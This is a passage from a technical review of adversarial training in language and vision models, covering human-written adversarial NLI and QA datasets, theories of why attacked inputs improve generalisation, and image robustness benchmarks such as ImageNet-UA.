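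Training on earlier rounds did little to improve performance on later ones. The writers in rounds two and three were trying to fool RoBERTa, so BERT gives a fairer test of whether the training carries over. After training on the first two rounds, BERT scored 33.4% on the third, no better than guessing. Adding the third round's training examples raised its score to 46.1%. Part of the difficulty was that the earlier rounds used only Wikipedia passages, while round three added news, fiction and speech.

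RoBERTa improved from 62.1% to 80.6% on a separate test of numerical reasoning but barely changed on tests with misspellings, misleading word overlap or added negation. The writers had used numbers in more than 30% of the examples sampled from each of the first two rounds, so the improvement came in a skill they had often attacked.

*Adversarial NLI* can't show how much of this is due to trying to fool a model, because its writers, passages and instructions also differed from those of the older datasets. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed these differences by randomly assigning writers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and received the same basic pay, with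 a bonus for each question that fooled a model.

The researchers then built three training sets of 11,300 questions each. The first contained only questions from the BERT group that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the BERT group's questions, and the third contained questions from the group without a model. For each passage, all three sets had the same number of questions. The researchers trained each model ten times on each set.

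The table shows RoBERTa's average scores. Each score is the percentage of its answers that exactly match the correct one. The adversarial tests are three older question sets that other people wrote to fool three different models. The other twelve tests are reading datasets on subjects such as news, films, trivia and biomedicine. "Original" means 23,100 existing questions from Google searches.

| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other tests |
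|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Written to fool BERT, random choice | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful only | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Original | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Original + written without a model | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Original + random choice | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original + successful only | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BERT raised its scores by about 9 points on other adversarial tests and lowered them by about 1 point elsewhere. Training only on the questions that succeeded in fooling BERT did not improve the adversarial scores further, and it lowered scores elsewhere much more. When those questions were added to the original data, RoBERTa did worse on the twelve other tests than with the original data alone, despite having 50% more examples. The benefits were less consistent for the other models, and training ELECTRA on questions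 written to fool it did not improve its scores on the adversarial tests.

The main exception among the twelve is DROP, where RoBERTa scored 38.1 after training on the random choice of adversarial questions and 24.4 after training on questions written without a model. People had also written DROP to fool a model, and many of its questions need arithmetic. In samples of 100, Kaushik and colleagues found 18 numerical questions in the random adversarial set and 7 in the ordinary one. Of the questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in an equally large ordinary set, probably because BERT answered such questions well. People trying to fool a model leave out the kinds of questions it already answers well, so a new model trained on their questions gets little practice with those kinds.

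### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped too soon. Over 20 rounds, they had three separate groups write statements for inference questions about just ten paragraphs. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool the same model throughout, and one tried to fool a model that was retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed checking.

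The test consisted of 1,000 statements that experts wrote to cover many kinds of reasoning, without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the best results over the first few rounds, but adding more of it then helped little. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% when trained on data from the group facing an updated model, and made 26% fewer errors than when trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The reduction in errors was only 16% when the researchers trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data.

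These results are compatible with the randomised study, which used about three questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues had around 700. With only three, obvious questions are still useful. After several hundred, a writer without a model is probably repeating old ideas, and a model that gets the easy ones right pushes the writer to try something new. Consistent with this, statements written against the updated model were more complex and more varied in wording.

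But the experts' test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data. On two inference tests with other text, models trained on any of the three datasets were about as accurate as the starting model. The twenty rounds had improved coverage of those ten paragraphs but not inference in general.

### What counted as another task

| Study | Training | Furthest test from the training data | Result there |
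|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Target task, perturbed embeddings | New examples of the same task | Small gains |
| *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* | Filling in words, perturbed embeddings | Different tasks, including biomedical text | Gains |
| Nie and colleagues | Inference, statements written to fool a model | Specialised inference tests | Large gain on numbers, little on most others |
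| Kaushik and colleagues | Reading questions written to fool a model | Reading questions from twelve other datasets | Usually losses |
| Wallace and colleagues | Inference about ten paragraphs | Inference about other text | No difference |

Only ALUM moved a model from one task to another. The studies of human-written questions kept the task and changed the data, so they tested distribution shift. Their poor results therefore don't contradict ALUM's gains, but they do show that training on hard examples isn't enough to produce broad improvement. The results probably differ in part because people trying to fool a model change the mix of topics and question types, while perturbing embeddings doesn't.

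Adversarial pre-training and human-written adversarial examples can also work together. After ALUM pre-training, RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on data that included the human-written examples in *Adversarial NLI* scored 57.0% on that dataset's test set. The ALUM paper reports a gain of 7.3 points, but its baseline of 49.7% covers only statements by writers whose work never appeared in the training data. For the full test set, Nie and colleagues report a baseline of 53.7%, and their scores for the separate rounds imply 55.0%. Measured against these figures, ALUM adds 2 or 3 points to what fine-tuning alone achieves.

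## Explanations of the gains: augmentation, multi-task learning and better features

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why training on attacked inputs sometimes improves performance on ordinary ones. The first is that adversarial examples are extra training data that make the model's output change more smoothly between similar inputs. The second is that ordinary and attacked inputs are two tasks, and a network learns more from both than from one. The third is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns that predict the answer but are easily disrupted, and the remaining patterns are more useful for other tasks. The third explanation fits transfer between image tasks best, while the first is more plausible for language models. The second has the least direct support.

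### Augmentation and smoothing

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training data. Adversarial examples are altered copies chosen to do damage, and a short derivation shows what training on them does. If δ is small, the loss at the altered input is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and g · δ multiplies each change by the matching entry of g and adds up the results. The attacker looks for the δ that makes this sum largest. Under an L∞ budget, that means changing every number by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient, which adds ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, or ε‖g‖₁. Under an L2 budget, the best δ points along g and adds ε‖g‖₂. Under an L1 budget, it puts the whole change on the number with the steepest gradient. In each case

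maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖\*

where ‖g‖\* is the dual norm, meaning the way of measuring g that matches the attacker's budget (L1 for an L∞ attacker, L2 for an L2 attacker, L∞ for an L1 attacker). The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs was an example: an L∞ change of 0.01 moved its score by 0.01 times the sum of the absolute weights.

Adversarial training with a small budget ε is therefore close to ordinary training plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, applied this to training on half ordinary and half attacked inputs, where the penalty has weight ε/2. With an L2 attacker, it is the same penalty that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, which is a reason to expect some benefit on ordinary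 inputs.

The benefit may be limited, partly because the approximation gets worse as ε grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient sizes differed strikingly between training and test images, so a network that is smooth around its training images may be much less smooth around new ones. When they kept training after the training loss had stopped improving, test accuracy could still rise a little, but only with much larger gradients. A gradient penalty would prevent those last few points of improvement.

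The effects of random noise on the loss mostly cancel. In an input with d numbers, a random change of L2 length ε typically moves the loss by about ε‖g‖₂/√d, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. For an ImageNet picture, √d is about 388, so the attacker's change moves the loss hundreds of times more than a random one of the same length. Training on random noise still smooths the model, but only through the smaller effects that this linear approximation leaves out.

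Comparing adversarial noise with random noise can test these explanations. If the gains come from smoothing in the most damaging direction, adversarial noise should beat random noise of the same size, but if they come from variety in the training data, random noise should do about as well, at least once its strength is tuned.

Researchers have compared the two kinds of noise in language models, with mixed results. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fine-tuned models on instructions and sample answers while adding fresh random noise to the embeddings. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers against those of an older OpenAI model, Text-Davinci-003. Fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, LLaMA-2-7B won 29.79% of comparisons without noise and 64.69% with it. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't change, so the noise seems to have affected the model's way of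 answering more than its knowledge.

The noise also made answers almost three times as long, and judges tend to prefer long answers, but length explains only part of the gain. When Jain and colleagues forced a LLaMA-1 model trained without noise to write answers as long as those of the model trained with noise, its win rate rose from 32.36% to 38.58%, still well below the noise-trained model's 61.99%.

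Jain and colleagues also compared random noise with FreeLB, the adversarial method of Zhu and colleagues, on LLaMA-1-7B with ChatGPT as the judge. Ordinary fine-tuning won 62.30% of comparisons, FreeLB 63.48% and random noise 67.45%. If the gains came from smoothing in the worst direction, FreeLB should have beaten random noise. Jain and colleagues suspect that noise keeps the model from memorising the exact wording of its training answers. In support, they found that the noise-trained model had a higher loss on its training data, a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and less word-for-word overlap with the training answers. They say they still don't conclusively understand why adding noise works.

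Cohen and colleagues argue for adversarial noise because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, but their results on text generation are mixed. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-1B on 200 examples from SQuAD and LLaMA-2-7B on 200 examples from TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets. SMART is another method that perturbs embeddings adversarially.

| Training | SQuAD, exact matches (%) | TweetQA, word overlap (%) |
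|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.92 | 68.09 |
| Random noise (NEFTune) | 59.72 | 69.34 |
| Adversarial noise (FreeLB) | 57.00 | 76.57 |
| Adversarial noise (SMART) | 52.64 | 66.71 |
| Most damaging of several rewrites | 59.84 | 80.81 |

Random noise does better than both adversarial methods on SQuAD but much worse than one of them on TweetQA. In the method Cohen and colleagues propose (last row), GPT-5.2 writes several versions of each training example, with paraphrases, typos and changes of style, and the model trains on whichever version gives the highest loss. This method did best on both tasks, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a randomly chosen rewrite, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from picking the highest-loss version and how much from having a stronger model write extra training data.

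Adversarial noise has a clearer advantage when the aim is to resist harm. *Vaccine* (2024) is a method for making a language model's safety training survive later fine-tuning on harmful data. In its experiments, increasing the amount of random noise cut the harmful score from 56.4 to 16.6, but also cut accuracy on the fine-tuning task from 93.8% to 46.6%. No amount of random noise did better than gradient-based noise on both measures at once. The gap was smaller in *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise in Pre-trained Medical Vision-Language Models* (2024), where a little random noise in the image captions helped almost as much as crafted noise, though larger amounts did more damage.

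Smoothing should also help most when training data are scarce, because a model with few examples can fit them with an unnecessarily jagged function. Cohen and colleagues did find larger gains with less data. On a small set of bank customers' questions, adversarial training raised accuracy by 23.6 points with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, but by only 1.3 points with full fine-tuning. If smoothing explains the gains, full fine-tuning should benefit more, because it adjusts more weights and so has more room to overfit. Cohen and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overfits to the adversarial examples themselves. Another possibility is that the LoRA model trained without adversarial examples had not finished learning, since the attack changed each number in the embeddings by only 0.0001, which is a small change to produce such a large gain.

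### Two tasks in one network

The multi-task explanation starts from the same mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. The training program minimises

λ · L(θ; x, y) + (1 − λ) · L(θ; x + δ, y)

where δ is an attack on the current network and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on ordinary inputs. Ordinary training has λ = 1, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues has λ = 0.

Whether the tasks help each other depends on their gradients with respect to the shared weights. Call these c for the ordinary ("clean") loss and a for the attacked loss. A small training step of size η changes the clean loss by about

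−η [ λ‖c‖² + (1 − λ) c · a ]

If c · a is positive, training on attacked inputs also helps on clean ones. Take λ = ½ and ‖c‖ = 1. With c · a = 0.5, the clean loss falls by 0.75η, compared with 0.5η from the clean half of the objective alone. With c · a = −1.5, it rises by 0.25η. Such a conflict is likely when there are many weakly predictive input features for which a larger weight lowers the clean loss but raises the attacked loss. A larger ε increases the number of these features.

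If the gains come from multi-task learning, a network should share most of its weights between the two tasks and keep some separate. AdvProp, with its second set of normalisation layers, and Generalist++, with its separate copies, both fit this prediction. But separate normalisation layers would also help if attacked images were just useful augmentation with different statistics. Passing randomly distorted images through AdvProp's second set of layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

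This explanation is also hard to separate from smoothing. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that for small ε and λ = ½, the two-task objective is the ordinary loss plus the gradient penalty. In a fully shared network, the two explanations therefore describe the same training problem. They can differ only when ε is large or when the network has separate parts for the two kinds of input.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, are sometimes relevant here because they connect the number of tasks to robustness, though in the other direction. They asked whether a network that learns several ordinary tasks becomes harder to attack. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average loss over M tasks. The gradient available to the attacker is the average of the M separate gradients, and if these point in unrelated directions they partly cancel.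 Under the simplifying assumptions that the gradients have zero mean, equal size and the same correlation r between every pair, the damage the attacker can do is proportional to

√[ (1 + (M − 1)r) / M ]

With four unrelated tasks (r = 0), the damage is half what it would be with one task. With r = 0.5 it is still 0.79 of the single-task damage, and with r = 1 the extra tasks give no benefit.

This mathematical analysis covers an attacker who has to damage every task at once. For an attacker who targets only one task, Mao and colleagues rely on experiments with photographs of indoor scenes and eleven tasks, such as labelling objects, estimating depth and finding edges. They paired each main task with each of the other ten as a helper, which gave 110 networks, and attacked only the main task. Under attack, 90 of the 110 did better than a network trained on the main task alone, and the average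 improvement over all 110 pairs was 10.23%. On unattacked images, 70 did better.

The effect depended heavily on which helper task was added. Adding depth estimation improved object labelling under attack by 44.61%, while adding a task about how light falls on surfaces made one kind of depth estimation 17.11% worse. The protection was also small in absolute terms. On street scenes, the score for labelling objects under the strongest attack rose from 5.04 to 6.24 out of 100, which is too low to count as a defence.

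Training on more tasks also helped adversarially trained networks. On the same street scenes, adversarial training lowered the score for labelling clean images from 48.58 to 41.95, and adding a second task raised it to as much as 43.65.

None of this establishes that adversarial training improves performance on other tasks. Mao and colleagues varied the number of tasks and measured robustness, but testing that claim requires varying robustness and measuring performance on other tasks. Extra tasks could reduce vulnerability by making gradients cancel, but that mechanism gives no reason for robustness to improve performance on other tasks. Their tasks also have different answers for the same image, while an ordinary image and its attacked version have the same answer. The gradients of the losses on ordinary and attacked images are probably much more alike, so the formula would predict little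 benefit from combining these losses.

The explanation also can't account for the best-known transfer results. Salman et al. and Utrera et al. trained their robust source networks only on attacked images (λ = 0), so the networks had no second task to learn from.

### Patterns that predict but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they use real information that people can't see. For a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted to have a mean of 0. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the right answer. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image to make y · f as small as possible. A useful feature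 that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, since both reduce the loss.

To test whether non-robust features exist in real images, they first built a version of CIFAR-10 from which most of them had gone:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random.
3. Adjust the second image over 1,000 small steps until the robust network's second-to-last layer gives nearly the same outputs for it as for x.
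4. Label the adjusted image with the class of x.
5. Train a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, with no attacks.

The adjusted images should contain the features of x that the robust network uses, while everything else in them comes from an unrelated picture and so gives no information about the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. They tested every network on the unadjusted test images.

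| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked, L2 0.25 (%) | Attacked, L2 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary, images adjusted with robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, images adjusted with ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

A network trained without attacks resisted almost half of the weaker ones, so some of the vulnerability comes from the data. Adversarial training on the original images still did far better, so the data doesn't explain all of it.

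In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each image, made a tiny change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures look normal but have the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on the original test set with the correct labels. Accuracy was 63.3% when the new class was chosen at random and 43.7% when it was always the next class on the list, compared with 10% for guessing.

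The second figure is stronger evidence. In that dataset, the visible content of a picture points consistently to the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would be wrong on nearly every test image. To reach 43.7%, the new network must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned must also hold for real cats and dogs. With random classes, a little visible information can leak into the labels, so it may explain part of that result.

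These experiments show that fragile patterns help within one dataset, but not that robust patterns help on *other* tasks, which the explanation requires. To fill this gap, Utrera and colleagues hypothesize that fragile patterns are often specific to the source dataset, so a network that gives them up loses accuracy there but loses little or none elsewhere.

The best evidence for that step comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a critique of the original paper. Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust image sets in the same way as that paper, then learned from them by several methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, supervised learning from robust images gave 88.0% of the accuracy available from the original images, and learning from non-robust ones gave 64.5%. With a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from pictures, the figures were 86.1%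 and 14.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That counts against calling them "features" in any deep sense, but it supports the idea that robust patterns transfer more easily. However, the experiment varied the learning method rather than the task, so the result may not hold for new tasks.

Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, under an L∞ budget, to attack networks trained on the robust images, and found only limited robustness. So cleaning the data doesn't replace adversarial training. Fragile patterns also don't explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights without adding or removing any predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such examples, and mention a construction by Nakkiran that produces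 them on purpose.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile patterns correspond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, adversarial training with a large budget would discard details that distinguish one breed from another. If the patterns were instead accidents of one dataset, removing them should help on every new task. The transfer results fit the first explanation better, since the robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 did much worse than the ordinary one on pets and birds.

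### Shape and texture

A more specific version of the features explanation is that ordinary networks rely heavily on texture, while adversarial training makes them rely on shape, which is more likely to mean the same thing in a new dataset. Utrera and colleagues tested networks on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted so that texture doesn't indicate the class. The ordinary network classified 11.4% of the pictures correctly and the adversarially trained one 20.1%. After fine-tuning on stylised images, the ordinary network scored 36.1% and the adversarially trained one 64.2%.

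Robust networks therefore depend less on texture. To test whether this is why they transfer well, Salman and colleagues compared them with networks that had learned to ignore texture by training on stylised images, without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks transferred better on every dataset. This means that ignoring texture is not enough to explain their advantage, although training on such unusual images may itself have harmed transfer.

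Training for shape bias can also improve robustness, but neither property guarantees the other. Utrera and colleagues found that adding stylised images to ordinary ones raised accuracy under a weak attack from 34.7% to 38.5%, but training on stylised images alone lowered it to 25.5%.

### Fine detail and coarse structure

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. High-frequency waves change quickly from pixel to pixel and carry fine detail, while low-frequency waves carry broad areas of light and dark. Yin and colleagues used this distinction to explain why adversarial training helps with noise and blur but hurts with fog and low contrast. Noise has much more high-frequency content than a natural image, and blur mostly alters fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

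One experiment tested networks on images with a single wave pattern added, always at the same strength, and varied the pattern's frequency. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on random noise both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail has to depend more on coarse structure, which fog disrupts.

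If this explanation is complete, just removing fine detail should have a similar effect. Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a low-pass filter, which blurs every image before the network receives it. The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26 | 93.69 | 87.25 | 92.35 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | 92.33 | 82.75 | 74.47 |
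| Glass blur | 56.77 | 80.46 | 80.17 | 87.70 |
| Fog | 89.97 | 71.94 | 72.63 | 81.91 |
| Low contrast | 82.25 | 57.03 | 77.00 | 69.17 |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 77.28 | 82.92 | 80.95 | 82.99 |

The filter and the random noise both did slightly better than adversarial training on average, and both cost less clean accuracy. For this budget and dataset, at least, the attacker's search added nothing to average accuracy under corruption. (Kireev and colleagues later found that adversarial training could beat simple noise, but with a budget chosen for the purpose.)

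Whether adversarial training helped at all depends on how the results are averaged. Mean accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but Yin and colleagues also report a score that divides a network's errors on each corruption by the ordinary network's errors before averaging, so that 100 means no change and lower is better. Adversarial training scored 108. Errors on shot noise fell by almost half, but errors on fog rose from 10% to 27%, and this near-tripling raises the average more than the drop in shot noise errors lowers it.

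Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness to corruption either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%, though it should have risen if frequency were the whole explanation. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, where natural images have little content, but needs the low ones.

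Training on more varied alterations worked better than any of these. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, averaged 86.13% accuracy and improved on the ordinary network for every corruption except pixelation, even after Yin and colleagues removed the transformations that resembled the test corruptions. For shifted data, variety may matter more than difficulty. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, architecture and training method. They also changed this sensitivity directly by adding a penalty during training, which improved accuracy on robustness tests. Because they altered the sensitivity itself, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

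### The explanations against the same facts

Gains in image transfer are largest when there are few labelled target images. This fits the features explanation well, because a network that already has suitable features needs few examples, while any network can learn them with enough examples. The simplest augmentation explanation doesn't apply, because Salman et al. and Utrera et al. fine-tuned only on ordinary target images, not adversarial ones. Smoothing would have to work indirectly, by giving the source network features that vary less from one image to the next.

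Every explanation allows for a best value of ε, since too much of any penalty does harm. The features and frequency explanations also predict that the best value depends on how fine the details separating the target classes are. Salman and colleagues supported this prediction by shrinking the sharper target images. Once those images had lost their detail, accuracy on them varied with ε in almost the same way as on the two CIFAR sets, which do best with larger values. A plain smoothing penalty does not explain why shrinking the images would change the best ε, because the source network and the number of target images stayed the same. The ten-point gains in the widest network at an ε of 0.01 fit none of the explanations, which is another reason to suspect the baseline.

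The features explanation predicts lower source accuracy alongside better transfer, but this result isn't enough to confirm it. The noise-trained models of Jain and colleagues also fitted their training data less well and other data slightly better, although the method didn't target fragile patterns. Penalizing steep gradients and favoring robust patterns may also be two descriptions of the same thing, since a fragile pattern is one where a small change in the input has a large effect.

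One experiment could help distinguish these explanations, and most of the materials already exist. Ilyas and colleagues made two adjusted versions of CIFAR-10, and networks trained on them in the ordinary way, without attacks or penalties, have similar clean accuracy (85.40% and 87.68%). The experiment would compare how well these networks transfer to new tasks. If the network trained on robust patterns transferred better, the content of the data would be enough to explain the gain. If the two transferred equally well, the smoothing done by adversarial training itself would look more important. The comparison should also include an ImageNet network trained behind a low-pass filter and one trained on random noise at its best strength. If either matched a robust network on new tasks, as both methods did on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, developers could get the benefit with a fraction of the compute.

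Choosing between these explanations is easier for text, because words have no texture or spatial frequency and the second term in ALUM's loss is a smoothness penalty by design. ALUM also beat ordinary pre-training of about the same duration, but that comparison lacked a control with random noise in place of the attack, which the NEFTune results make necessary.

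## Experiments on image classifiers under unseen attacks

Training an image classifier against pixel noise makes it more resistant to many attacks that were not used in training, including some that look nothing like noise. The gain is usually much smaller than training on the new attack would give, and against a few attacks there is almost none. Training harder on the original attack, or fine-tuning on a different one, can remove resistance the network already had.

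### The first ImageNet-UA

The broadest early evidence comes from 48 networks that Kang and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The table covers the networks trained on L∞ or L2 noise. Budgets are on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, so an L2 budget of 2,400 is about 9.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L∞ and L2 scores are the UAR for those attacks, and the mUAR is the average UAR for six other attacks that these networks were not trained on.

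| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | L∞ score | L2 score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 150 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
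| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 150 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.1 points but raises the mUAR from 14.0 to 27.1, more than a third of the largest improvement in the table.

L∞ training stops improving robustness to unseen attacks at a budget of about 4. Between 4 and 32, the L∞ score rises from 72.1 to 88.1 while the mUAR falls from 42.3 to 31.8. Lower clean accuracy doesn't fully explain the fall, since the L2 network with a budget of 4,800 has even lower clean accuracy and an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues think that at large budgets the network fits L∞ noise and does worse on everything else. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would choose the network with a budget of 16, which resists unseen attacks less well than the one with a budget of 4. OpenAI, where some of this work took place, advises researchers to test against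 distortions unlike those used in training.

L2 training did best, with an mUAR of 50.7. It helped substantially against every unseen attack, including warping, snow and striped Gabor noise, except fog. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks worse at recognising foggy images. For each attack, the best network trained on it scored above 80, and often above 90, so L2 training gives roughly half the improvement over no defence that training on the attack itself gives.

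Training on L∞ and L2 noise together barely raised the mUAR, to 50.9, and took twice the compute of L2 training. At each step, Kang and colleagues attacked every image both ways and trained on whichever version gave the higher loss.

Other combinations did worse than training on one attack alone. A network trained on L1 noise scored 87 against L1 attacks and 59 against L∞ attacks. Adding L∞ noise to its training lowered these scores to 62 and 44. The drop in the L∞ score suggests that the joint training itself went badly, because that score should have risen if the two attacks were only competing for the network's capacity.

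A network can also gain resistance without seeing any adversarial examples. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the mUAR of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. The network's score rose from 15.8 to 28.6 against fog but stayed at 1.8 against the JPEG attack. The baseline mUAR is 13.2 instead of 14.0 because these networks were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised its mUAR by less, from 13.4 to 19.0.

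### The 2023 version

The newer benchmark uses all 1,000 classes, and some of its eight attacks are stranger than the earlier ones. "Wood" overlays a pattern of rings, "glitch" greys the image and shifts the colours within horizontal bands, and "kaleidoscope" covers the image with coloured polygons. Kaufmann and colleagues report the accuracies (%) below. The first three columns are ResNet-50s, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 5. The ViT-base is a vision transformer trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and DINOv2 is a larger vision transformer with no adversarial training.

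| Test | Ordinary | L∞-trained | L2-trained | ViT-base, L∞-trained | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| Warping | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
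| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Gabor noise | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 29.9 |
| UA2 (mean of the eight attacks) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 27.7 |

Training the ResNet-50 on L2 noise helps it a lot against JPEG attacks, but training it on either kind of noise barely helps against kaleidoscope attacks. Even the better average score, 13.9, is low for a network that classifies 56.1% of clean images correctly. The people in Kaufmann and colleagues' study recognised more than 90% of attacked images.

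L2 training helped substantially against Gabor noise in the first version of the benchmark but hardly at all in the second. One likely reason is that the first version averages results over six attack strengths, some of them mild, while the second uses a single medium strength.

Adversarial training improves accuracy here only when the attack is optimised. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the same eight effects at random, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2%, the L2-trained one 43.2% and the L∞-trained one 40.6%. The adversarially trained networks scored lower because their clean accuracy is lower. They kept a slightly larger share of their clean accuracy (77% and 74%) than the ordinary network did (73%).

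CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and uses no adversarial examples, raised the UA2 of a ResNet-50 from 1.6 to 6.1 and its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%. It scored 17.9% against warping, higher than both kinds of adversarial training. Modern pre-training also helps. ConvNeXt-V2, which adds self-supervised pre-training and a new normalisation layer to the ConvNeXt network, scored 19.1, compared with 10.6 for the original network of the same size.

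### How good is DINOv2?

DINOv2 has the highest score on the benchmark, 27.7, but this does not show that large-scale pre-training makes adversarial training unnecessary. DINOv2 is a larger network than the adversarially trained ViT-base and learned from a different and much larger collection of images. Measuring what adversarial training contributed would require a comparison with the same kind of ViT-base trained without it.

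The ranking also depends on one attack, kaleidoscope. Without it, the ViT-base would average 28.3 and DINOv2 25.1. DINOv2 is far ahead on warping and kaleidoscope, while the ViT-base is far ahead on JPEG and snow.

A more serious concern is that the attacks on DINOv2 may not have worked properly. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 16.7% at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255, a suspiciously small drop for a budget four times as large. Stronger attacks from AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.0% at every budget. The same attacks at 4/255 lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight UA2 attacks also rely on projected gradient descent, so stronger optimisation might lower DINOv2's score much more than the ViT-base's, which could easily erase its 1.9-point lead.

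### Training on several norms

The failed attempts at joint training left open whether a better method could combine L1, L2 and L∞ noise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) presents a method called MSD, which trains the network on a single attack that can switch norms between steps, instead of several separate ones. At each step, the attack computes the best update under each norm and takes the one that increases the loss most.

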